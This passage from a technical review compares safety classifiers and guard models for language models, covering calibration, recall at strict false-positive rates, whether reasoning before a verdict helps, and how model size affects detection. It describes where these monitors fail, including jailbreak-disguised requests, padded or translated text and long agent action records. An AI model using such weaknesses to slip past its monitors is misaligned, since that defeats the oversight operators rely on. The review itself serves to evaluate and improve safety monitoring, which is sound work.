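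ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 600 of them and gets 80% of those right. It is 70% confident in the other 400 and gets 65% of those right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15% and 5%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%.

The nine models' average ECE on answers ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a Llama-based classifier from HarmBench. Most were overconfident. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. Jailbreaks widened the gap between confidence and accuracy when the models classified prompts. WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on one set of adversarial prompts, despite an F1 of 92.8.

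Reliability also depended on which chatbot had written the answer. On answers to jailbreak attempts, Llama Guard's F1 was 44.4 when the answers came from Llama 2 and 74.6 when they came from Koala, another open model. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 80.0 to 94.5 across chatbots. The subsets were small, but the paper's explanation is plausible: Llama Guard was trained on answers from a single model family, while WildGuard was trained on a more varied mix. An operator who puts a classifier behind a new chatbot can't assume its old error rates still hold.

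Liu and colleagues tried three repairs that need no retraining:

- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, as in ShieldGemma's formula. They fitted the constant on XSTest and applied it to the other sets. On answers it helped eight of the nine models, but by 3.3 percentage points at most.
- Contextual calibration feeds the model an empty input, such as a single space, and corrects for whatever preference it shows for one label. This helped most models on prompts. On answers it often backfired, and raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 24.0% to 30.6%.
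- Batch calibration estimates the same preference from a batch of unlabelled real inputs. It did worse than the empty input for most models on prompts, probably because it mistakes a batch full of harmful items for a biased model.

The empty-input test also gave early evidence that the prompt can affect how a classifier judges the answer. When the answer was just a space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one.

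Later results for temperature scaling are more encouraging. In July 2026, Hu's *Safety-Flag* compared six general-purpose models with four dedicated guards on about 200 items from each of seven test sets. Fitting one temperature per model cut the general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one test set and applied it to others, so temperature scaling seems to work best when the operator has labelled data that resembles the traffic. Before scaling, the dedicated guards were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 13% on sets that did not overlap with their training data, against 20.5% for the general-purpose models.

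Newer guards do not consistently have lower expected calibration error (ECE). Lek and colleagues found an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 9.5% for the older Llama Guard 3. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest at 8.75%. It hides parts of the text and compares how well it can reconstruct them given the label "safe" and given the label "unsafe", rather than predicting a verdict word. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so a single alarming phrase is less likely to determine the result.

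Good calibration helps people interpret the scores, but it is a poor guide to how many harmful answers a classifier misses. Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of harmful items. Recalibrating the scores with temperature scaling also can't improve recall at a 1% false positive rate, because it doesn't change their order.

### Asking for evidence with the verdict

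One might expect fewer false alarms from a classifier that has to quote the offending passage. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested this with general-purpose language models. They built 1,505 pairs in which one response to a task misbehaves and the other is benign, and ran 22 models on them. Some 1,172 of the 3,010 items concern safety and permissions, such as compliance with a harmful request or insecure code. The rest concern flattery, bias and cheating on tasks, which are outside ordinary content moderation. For four models the paper gives full results for a bare verdict and for a verdict with quoted evidence:

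| Model | Miss rate, bare | Miss rate, evidence | False alarms, bare | False alarms, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four models, but only Qwen3-14B also had fewer false alarms. In the other three, false alarms rose by more than misses fell. On the safety items alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash's misses fell from 6% to 1%, while its false alarms rose from 40% to 66%. Yang and colleagues suspect that asking for evidence encourages models to over-interpret text that is easy to quote.

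The evidence prompt requires the verdict before the quotations, so the quotations can't inform the verdict, just as ShieldGemma's explanation can't affect its score. The longer prompt adds other instructions too, such as to be conservative and to rate severity. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how prompt wording shifts a classifier's balance of errors than about the value of reasoning before a verdict.

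Fine-tuning had a larger but narrow effect. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code with security flaws cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. The same trained model missed 86% of code that circumvents the task's tests or instructions.

### From test scores to deployment

Public scores are most useful for ruling classifiers out. On Hu's items, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful content and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, though part of ShieldGemma's miss rate is due to its policy covering only four types of harm. Neither is likely to do better against people trying to evade it. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, partly because the tests are public and developers may have trained on similar data. WildGuard and Aegis, for example, were trained on data that overlaps with the test sets of the same names.

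Balanced tests also don't show how much the best choice of classifier depends on the base rate, the share of content that is harmful. Hu calculated the total weighted error at different base rates. When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, Qwen2.5-32B was the best choice at a base rate of 50%. At 10% or less, OLMo-2-7B was the best choice because it rarely flags safe content, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. At 1%, OLMo-2-7B is still the best choice when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, and live traffic may have a far lower base rate than that.

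The usual results also omit recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the measure Chegini and colleagues used. Tests made of difficult safe prompts can't supply the false-positive rate for ordinary traffic. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which includes questions like how to kill a mosquito, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%. Those figures mainly show which model more often flags harmless prompts because of alarming words.

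Most test items are also short, in English and limited to a single exchange. When Lek and colleagues padded prompts with harmless filler, several guard models became much less accurate if the decisive words came early. In the Qwen Team's tests on translated answers, WildGuard's F1 fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic.

Scores drop most on AI agents, whose output is a long record of actions and results. *StepGuard* (2026) tested guard models on three sets of such records. Qwen3Guard 8B had an average F1 of 19.1 and Llama Guard 3 had 15.7, while the general-purpose GPT-5.4 reached 84.4. *BraveGuard* (2026) also found that Qwen3Guard scored close to zero on records of agents operating a computer. After further training for that task, it scored above 80, so its original training data seems to be a large part of the problem.

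Rankings can also reverse between tests. *SafePro* (2026) tested guard models on unsafe instructions for professional agents. gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of them and Qwen3Guard 8B detected 10.9%. In the 14-model comparison, a smaller Qwen3Guard model had come first and gpt-oss-safeguard second to last. The two tests used different policies and kinds of text, and gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it answers. Even so, a company that chose its agent monitor from the 14-model ranking would have picked a Qwen3Guard model over gpt-oss-safeguard, which detected far more of the unsafe instructions in *SafePro* than Qwen3Guard 8B did.

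## Does letting the classifier reason make it more reliable?

gpt-oss-safeguard's lead in *SafePro* could come from its reasoning, but it could also come from its size, training data or anything else that separates it from Qwen3Guard. To isolate the effect of reasoning, one has to run the same model with and without it. The studies that do this mostly find that reasoning hurts at strict thresholds. With reasoning, small and medium-sized models often get slightly more verdicts right at the default threshold of 0.5. But when the threshold has to keep the false positive rate (FPR) at or below 1%, they usually catch far fewer unsafe items than they do when they answer at once.

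### The case for reasoning

A classifier that answers at once must reach its verdict in a single pass. Some cases seem to need several steps, such as working out what a user wants behind a fictional story and then whether the answer provides it, and written reasoning lets a model take them one at a time. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare this to slow thinking in people and argue that single-pass classifiers often confuse harmful text with harmless text on a sensitive subject. *RSafe* (2025) predicts that reasoning will also help guard models handle new attacks and new kinds of harm. This is plausible because a model that can apply a policy step by step should depend less on having seen similar cases in training.

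Early results from general-purpose models gave this view some support. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's average F1 on answers rose from 69.4 to 74.5 when it was prompted to think step by step, while GPT-4's rose only from 71.8 to 72.4. The figures are noisy because GPT-4o declined to judge about 37% of the items and the researchers counted each refusal as a positive verdict.

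### Three guard models trained on written reasoning

To build GuardReasoner, Liu, Gao and colleagues took four public sets of labelled prompts and answers. They gave GPT-4o each item together with its correct labels, and asked it to write the steps that lead there. This produced about 127,000 samples with 460,000 reasoning steps. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in two stages:

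1. The model learned to write the reasoning R and then the labels Y for a prompt X and an answer S. Training minimised −log P(R, Y | instruction, X, S).
2. The model judged each training item several times. If it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the team treated the item as hard and trained the model to prefer a correct output over an incorrect one. Items with more wrong outputs counted for more.

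The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner reached an average F1 of 84.1 across judging prompts, judging answers and recognising refusals, compared with 63.3 for Llama Guard 3. The two models also had different training data, so a fairer baseline is the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same four datasets with labels only. On judging answers, which is the task of an output classifier, this baseline scored 79.8 and GuardReasoner scored 81.0, so reasoning added 1.2 points.

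Reasoning seemed to help much more on prompts (15 points) and refusals (33 points), but the baseline for those two tasks looks suspiciously weak. It scored 56.6 on refusals, while the same model trained on only one of the four sets scored 87.7. Adding labelled data should rarely lower a score that much.

GuardReasoner also generates about 260 tokens per item, compared with 17 for the baseline. The average time per item rose only from 14 to 36 milliseconds, but these averages seem to come from running many items in parallel, so a single user would wait longer than that.

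Wen and colleagues trained ThinkGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3, on BeaverTails items and a critique of each one. GPT-4o and another large model wrote the critiques, again with access to the correct label. ThinkGuard's F1 averaged 74.8 over four test sets, compared with 72.3 for the same model trained only on labels and 64.4 for the original Llama Guard 3.

Like ShieldGemma, though, ThinkGuard gives its label before its explanation, so it doesn't reason before classifying. Its 2.5-point gain suggests that training on explanations helps, especially with unfamiliar data. ThinkGuard gained most on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, while the label-only version did slightly better on BeaverTails, the training dataset.

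Reflect-Guard does reason first, but it judges only prompts. Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, had GPT-4o-mini write a few sentences about the intent behind each of 1,000 prompts, 773 of them harmful. They then spent about an hour fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 to write such a passage before its verdict. On WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, many of which use role play or fiction to hide a harmful request, recall rose by 40.8 percentage points. The team's other versions show where that gain came from:

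| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Recall on adversarial prompts | F1 on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3% | 77.0 |
| Asked to reason, without training | 48.7% | 76.1 |
| Trained on labels only | 84.5% | 86.0 |
| Trained on reasoning written without seeing the labels | 84.8% | 83.6 |
| Trained on reasoning written with the labels in view | 92.1% | 84.2 |

Training on labels alone produced 33.2 points of the 40.8-point gain. The other 7.6 points almost disappeared when GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning without being given the answer. They also came with more false positives. The published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 15% for the full version, compared with 10% for the label-only version and 4% for the original.

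Lin and colleagues argue that Reflect-Guard learned to recognise disguised harmful requests rather than just becoming stricter. The evidence suggests this because Reflect-Guard flagged more adversarial prompts than the label-only version but was more cautious about flagging ordinary ones. Their interpretation seems reasonable, although it rests on one training run. Reflect-Guard also flagged harmless prompts that resembled disguised requests, such as one asking an "editor" to review a controversial academic article.

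### The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Unlike these three teams, Chegini and colleagues reported recall at a fixed low FPR. They did so for five general-purpose models, three reasoning models, and a Llama 3 8B model that they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. They used nine safety test sets, four of prompts and five of answers. They also tested hallucination detection, which means checking whether an answer is faithful to a source text, on six other sets.

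The researchers switched off reasoning in the models built to reason by inserting an empty reasoning block, so the models went straight to the answer. With or without reasoning, the researchers took the score from the probabilities of the two labels, so an operator can set a threshold in either case.

Reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on the safety sets from 76.9% to 80.6%, but cut its recall at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%:

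| Test set | Judges | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR without | Recall at 1% FPR with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 86.7% | 92.6% | 63.0% | 27.3% |
| WildGuardTest | Prompts | 89.2% | 90.4% | 60.2% | 23.7% |
| AegisSafetyTest | Prompts | 87.2% | 87.5% | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 66.6% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 19.0% |
| XSTest | Answers | 95.7% | 84.8% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
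| BeaverTails | Answers | 75.0% | 77.3% | 30.7% | 8.4% |
| HarmBench | Answers | 83.4% | 70.9% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| WildGuardTest | Answers | 65.4% | 75.1% | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| SafeRLHF | Answers | 66.0% | 64.5% | 13.0% | 1.9% |

The classifier is worse at judging answers than its overall averages suggest. Without reasoning, its recall at 1% FPR, weighted by the size of the sets, is about 56% on prompts but only 26% on answers, so it misses about three quarters of unsafe answers. With reasoning, recall falls to 24% on prompts and 5% on answers.

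XSTest is the one set of answers with high recall, but it has only 446 items. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows at most four, and a handful of confident mistakes can lower recall from 78% to zero.

The models without safety fine-tuning show the same pattern on the safety sets, with very different sizes of effect:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR without | Recall at 1% FPR with |
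|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

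Reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate for all eight models, and only the smallest gained much accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the prompt. When the prompt also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence, its recall was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

Reasoning before answering lowered Llama 3 8B's recall by only about two points before fine-tuning, but by 26 points after training on GuardReasoner's data. Training on written reasoning therefore seems to cause much of the drop, at least in this model. The same training raised the model's recall from 31.8% to 40.0% when it answered without reasoning. This resembles ThinkGuard's result, but without a version trained only on the labels, it's unclear whether the reasoning text or just the labels helped.

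Even the accuracy gain may not reflect better judgement. On the OpenAI Moderation set, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4%, but the area under its ROC curve fell from 0.950 to 0.921. The scores without reasoning separated safe from unsafe prompts better, but 0.5 was a bad threshold for them. The average area was also higher without reasoning, at 0.884 compared with 0.855. An operator who can adjust the threshold may not need reasoning to improve accuracy.

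Chegini and colleagues conclude that classifiers do better with reasoning when higher false positive rates (FPRs) are acceptable. This mostly holds in their hallucination tests, but not on their safety sets. There, even at a 15% FPR, four of the five general-purpose models had lower average recall with reasoning than without it, and the fifth, Qwen2.5 32B, had the same recall either way.

### Why confident errors can't be filtered out

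At a 1% FPR, recall depends on how the highest-scoring safe items compare with the unsafe ones.

Without reasoning, the score for an input x is p(unsafe | x). With reasoning, it is p(unsafe | x, r), where r is the reasoning the model wrote for that input. If r ends by describing the text as dangerous, the model is almost certain to choose the label "unsafe", because any other label would contradict r. The score then mostly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning, and gives little information about how doubtful that conclusion was.

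Chegini and colleagues traced this process by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the score at that point. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 0.09 at the start to 0.99 at the end. With a threshold of 0.5, the prompt would have passed at first, but by the end it would have been flagged even with a threshold of 0.95. The average score for other safe items that the models wrongly flagged also climbed steadily. Part of that climb is inevitable, since the researchers selected items for which the reasoning ended in the wrong verdict, but selection alone doesn't explain why the scores ended so close to 1.

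With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for its mistakes. This pattern is called score polarisation. Without reasoning, the scores were more moderate, and many mistakes fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Recall at a given FPR depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores are not harmful in themselves. The problem arises when right and wrong verdicts both get scores near 1 and the order of those scores has little to do with which verdicts are right.

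Suppose there are 1,000 safe items and 100 unsafe ones. After reasoning, the classifier gives a score of about 0.99 to 80 of the unsafe items and, mistakenly, to 30 of the safe ones. If we allow only ten false alarms, the threshold has to exclude 20 of those 30 mistakes. If the safe and unsafe items in this group are ranked in random order, the threshold also excludes two thirds of the correct flags, and recall drops from 80% to about 27%. If the 30 mistakes had scored 0.6 instead, a threshold of 0.7 would have excluded them all without losing any of the 80 correct flags.

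Recall at 1% FPR can therefore fall even when reasoning corrects most mistakes. Without reasoning, the original Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms, but the model's recall at 1% FPR still fell slightly.

### Stated confidence, certainty prompts and combined scores

One possible remedy is to score outputs by the model's stated confidence. Reasoning improves these scores, and raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR from 10.0% to 15.5%, but that is still only half the recall that token probabilities gave without reasoning. On BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmBench, stated confidence gave zero recall at 1% FPR with or without reasoning.

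Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction made less difference without reasoning, so the gap between the two methods narrowed, but the researchers still found that answering without reasoning worked better overall.

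Hallucination detection was the clearest exception. On CovidQA, where the model checks answers about COVID-19 against a source text, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. K2-Think and the DeepSeek model improved by similar amounts. With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, compared with 17.3% of safe items on the safety sets, so there were few confident mistakes to exclude at 1% FPR. Lynx, a detector trained specifically for hallucinations, still did better on CovidQA without reasoning.

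Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better still on CovidQA, with 79.2% recall, and Chegini and colleagues recommend it to get the benefits of both. In their safety classification results, however, averaging changed the five general-purpose models' recall at 1% FPR by between −3.1 and +1.3 percentage points compared with answering without reasoning. An operator would have to run reasoning on every item for almost no gain in recall at this strict threshold.

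### Removing only the reasoning from training

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on GuardReasoner's data, one to write the reasoning and then the labels, and one to give only the labels. The label-only version was never trained to reason, so this is not quite the same as switching reasoning off in a model trained to use it. Both versions used the same examples, optimiser and schedule, and each had three training runs. Average F1 across prompts, answers and refusals was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

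This result also casts doubt on GuardReasoner's ablation. Liu, Gao and colleagues reported an average F1 of only 74.7 for their label-only classifier, which used the same base model and nearly the same training data as Na's. A poorly trained baseline could account for most of the improvement they attributed to reasoning.

Na also released LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter bidirectional encoder trained only on labels. It scored 82.9, compared with 82.1 for the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, and used roughly a hundredth of the compute. At 1% FPR, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and GuardReasoner's was 10.1%. This gap is consistent with Chegini and colleagues' results, but the two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in reasoning. Na concludes that reasoning does not help at 3 billion parameters either, but that conclusion also relies on comparing GuardReasoner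 with the encoder. The controlled evidence covers the 1-billion-parameter Llama and a smaller T5 model, whose F1 fell seven points when it reasoned.

Reasoning may have made so little difference because the reasoning guard settles on its verdict early and then mostly justifies it, as Na infers from two results. When Na had the guard regenerate its reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. A linear probe, trained to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, was just as confident when applied near the start.

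This and the harmless prompt whose score rose from 9% to 99% can both be true, because Chegini and colleagues averaged over mistakes, while Na measured all inputs. Reasoning could leave 95% of verdicts unchanged and still make the classifier much worse at a 1% false positive rate, because a few confident mistakes are enough to do so.

### Can reasoning help a monitor to see what comes next?

Judging a single answer may not take many reasoning steps, but *PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a task that seems to require more. It contains 1,000 short records of actions in fields such as academia, law and cybersecurity. The monitor sees only the actions before any openly unethical act and has to predict whether one is coming. In one case, someone makes a series of individually reasonable changes to an admissions rubric that together make it easier to favour particular candidates later.

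People did well at this, with an average F1 of 0.91. Reasoning lowered the F1 of all four Qwen3 models:

| Model | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.667 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.510 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.727 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.796 | 0.588 |

The result for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model is the most informative. The smallest model's score without reasoning is the same as it would get by always predicting misconduct, so its decline means little. For the 4B and 30B models, the researchers used separately trained reasoning and non-reasoning versions, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference.

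Reasoning also made the 8B model flag fewer cases. If 8% of cases were unethical, its precision would rise from 44.5% to 82.8%, but its miss rate would also rise, from 31.8% to 44.5%. An operator with limited review time might well prefer that. *PreAct-Bench* doesn't compare the two modes at the same false-positive rate, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made the model worse at distinguishing unethical cases from ethical ones or just less willing to flag them. The 30B reasoning version missed many more unethical cases than the version without reasoning, with no gain in precision.

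The reasoning models missed cases mainly because they gave too much weight to formal procedures and evaluated each step alone, without considering where the steps led. One model's reasoning flagged a reviewer's plan to "retain final control and authorship" as problematic, then accepted it as standard practice because the editor had approved it. Here the reasoning dismissed a justified suspicion, unlike in Chegini and colleagues' examples, where it led to false alarms.

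### Would better models, more samples or harder tests change the result?

The models in these studies are small or dated. Na's controlled test was run at about a billion parameters, and Chegini and colleagues' safety models had at most 32 billion and date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes in their reasoning, and results on CovidQA show that reasoning can help at 1% FPR when mistakes are rare. The hallucination tests offer slight support for this, since reasoning lowered recall by 11 points for the 8-billion-parameter Lynx and only 3 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The safety tests show no such trend, as the loss among the Qwen2.5 models was 12 points at 7B, 2 at 14B and 12 at 32B. None of these studies compares a frontier model from 2026 with and without reasoning at a strict threshold, so their figures shouldn't be applied to one.

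Another reply is that one piece of reasoning is too small a sample. An operator could generate K of them and average the scores:

score = (1/K) × Σ p(unsafe | x, rₖ)

Averaging the scores from several attempts would restore some of the uncertainty that a single attempt's score loses. If 70% of a model's attempts end in "unsafe", the average will be near 0.7, while a single attempt gives a score near 0 or 1. But averaging can't correct mistakes that the model makes every time, and Na's 5% figure suggests that attempts usually agree, at least in a small model trained on reasoning. Taking ten samples from GuardReasoner would also mean generating about 2,600 tokens per verdict.

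*PreAct-Bench* offers some support for sampling. It ran each model ten times and used the share of "malicious" predictions as a probability. The 8B model's probabilities were much closer to people's ratings with reasoning than without it, but asking the model for a rating from 0 to 5 gave an even closer match. Neither result shows how averaging would affect recall at 1% FPR.

Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner while reading only the first 512 tokens, and a single direction in LeanGuard's internal representation separated harmful from harmless items with an area under the ROC curve of 0.926. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that combine several rules or require the model to look something up. *PreAct-Bench* suggests that reasoning won't necessarily help more on harder tasks, but it tests foresight rather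 than the application of a complicated policy.

Benchmark labels may be a bigger problem than difficulty. Liu, Gao and colleagues asked three people to re-examine items on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the official label. Their corrections raised its F1 on prompts from 81.1 to 89.9. This gain overstates the effect of wrong labels, because the annotators saw GuardReasoner's explanations and reviewed only its apparent errors. Even so, very few wrong labels could distort recall at 1% FPR. If 2% of the items labelled "safe" are really unsafe, a confident and correct classifier will score them near 1, and they will count as false alarms. A less confident classifier might lose less recall. Some of the recall lost with reasoning could therefore come from confident, correct scores on mislabelled items. Relabelling the highest-scoring "safe" items in each mode would show how much.

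### When each mode wins

For blocking responses in live traffic, the evidence favours a classifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first, with a threshold tuned on the operator's own data. When Chegini and colleagues read scores from token probabilities, all nine models had higher average recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the safety sets if they skipped the reasoning. Skipping it also uses a fraction of the tokens. Training on explanations may still help such a classifier, as ThinkGuard suggests, if the verdict comes before the explanation.

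The case for reasoning is stronger when nobody can tune the threshold, for example because the software returns only a label. Reasoning is also worth trying when the verdict depends on comparing an answer with a document, or when a fast classifier has already removed most of the safe traffic. In the last case, a higher false positive rate affects far fewer people, which is one reason OpenAI can place a reasoning monitor behind its fast biology classifier.

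If people need explanations, the operator can generate them only for flagged items, after the verdict. They will help a reviewer find the relevant passage, but they won't show how the classifier reached its score.

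## Is the limit the base model's ability to classify?

When a fast classifier with a few billion parameters misses three quarters of unsafe answers at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), its base model's limited capability seems to be only part of the problem. Some of these classifiers match frontier models on answers that are plainly harmful or plainly safe, and retraining a base model has often helped more than replacing it with a larger one. Disputed labels could account for much of the rest, although nobody has measured how much.

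### Five explanations of the same error

A guard model might mark an answer explaining how to forge a reference letter as safe for several reasons. It may have failed to detect the answer's purpose. It may have detected the purpose but given "unsafe" a probability of 0.4 when the threshold was 0.5. Its training data may have labeled this kind of fraud as harmless. The operator's policy may not mention forged letters, so two careful people would label the answer differently. Or the text may not show whether the letter is a prop for a play.

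These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The base model can't tell the cases apart | More capable models make fewer errors, and retraining the same model soon stops helping |
| The model can tell, but its score reads this out badly | Another threshold, prompt or way of reading the same model recovers the lost accuracy |
| Training taught the wrong boundary | Other training data fixes the errors without a new base model |
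| The labels or policy are unclear | People disagree about the same items, and relabelling the test changes the error rate |
| The text lacks the information needed | No model can do better from the text alone, but extra context changes the right verdict |

More than one can be true of the same classifier.

### Do more capable models make fewer errors?

The best-known evidence that ability is the limit comes from BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five safeguards on the market with general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, which they asked only to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The general-purpose models did better overall, and they concluded that none of the five safeguards was fit for high-stakes use. The title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI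 research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

The comparison is weaker evidence about base models than its title suggests. Several of the safeguards were built to detect jailbreaks rather than harmful subjects. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct questions in some of the most dangerous categories, yet Mariaccia and colleagues report that such systems would flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template. A detector that behaves like this has learned to recognise the template, which suggests that its training, rather than its base model, is the limit. The team couldn't plot accuracy against size because it didn't know the size of most of the products. BELLS also tested only prompts, in early 2025.

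Its successor gave a different result. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems and included chatbot answers, 1,000 harmful and 300 benign:

| Model | Type | Recall on harmful answers | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | Guard | 92.8% | 0.7% |
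| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guard | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The difference between Qwen3Guard 8B and GPT-5.2 is not statistically significant, and even the 0.6-billion-parameter guard is only three points behind. However, all the answers are synthetic and deliberately clear-cut, and with 300 benign items, the true FPR could be as high as 1.3% even when the measured FPR is zero. Ministral's first place is also somewhat suspect because a Mistral-based model wrote the test material. In an early run on prompts, Ministral scored about 97%, which dropped to 94% after Waibl and colleagues had another model paraphrase the synthetic prompts. They had the answers paraphrased too, but had no human-written answers to check whether this had worked.

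Results on the same benchmark's prompts are the clearest sign that a classifier can miss harmful content for reasons other than lack of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 74.0% of harmful prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6%, while Qwen3Guard, with just 0.6 billion parameters, caught 92.7%. A model that small seems unlikely to understand requests better than Claude does. Claude probably applies a different standard when asked whether a prompt is harmful. Sonnet caught 94% of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but only 49% of those about privacy.

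### Comparing sizes within one family

A fairer test of ability is to compare small and large versions of the same guard. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for three sizes of Qwen3Guard, and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports scores for different sizes of GuardReasoner and ShieldGemma. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Ettin, a recent bidirectional encoder, on the same data.

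| Family | Sizes | Measure | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B and 8B | Average F1, seven sets of answers | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B and 8B | Recall on BELLS-O answers | 92.8% | 95.8% |
| GuardReasoner (reasons first) | 1B and 8B | Average F1, five sets of answers | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| Ettin | 0.15B and 0.4B | F1 on answers with little dispute | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B and 9B | Average F1, five sets of answers | 33.8 | 57.6 |

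The largest Qwen3Guard is 13 times the size of the smallest but scored only half a point higher on F1, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 85.3, slightly below both. ShieldGemma improved much more with size, but much of that gain may come from the threshold, since Lek and colleagues found that 0.5 is too high for the 2-billion-parameter version.

Model size could matter more at strict thresholds than F1 shows. The only comparisons of sizes within a model family at such thresholds come from the general-purpose models that Chegini and colleagues tested. Without reasoning, recall at 1% FPR rose by ten points between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, but by less than three between Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. Size seems to help most among the smallest models, and Qwen2.5 32B still misses nearly two thirds of unsafe items at that threshold.

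On disguised requests, more capable models mainly raised fewer false alarms. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of newer and older, or larger and smaller, general models on jailbreak prompts, counting a harmless request in a jailbreak template as benign. The FPR fell in five pairs, but in three of those the newer or larger model also caught fewer attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and both caught about 77% of the harmful ones. The same recall at a lower FPR means the model separates harmful from harmless prompts better, which helps an operator limited by false alarms.

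### How much can a very small encoder do?

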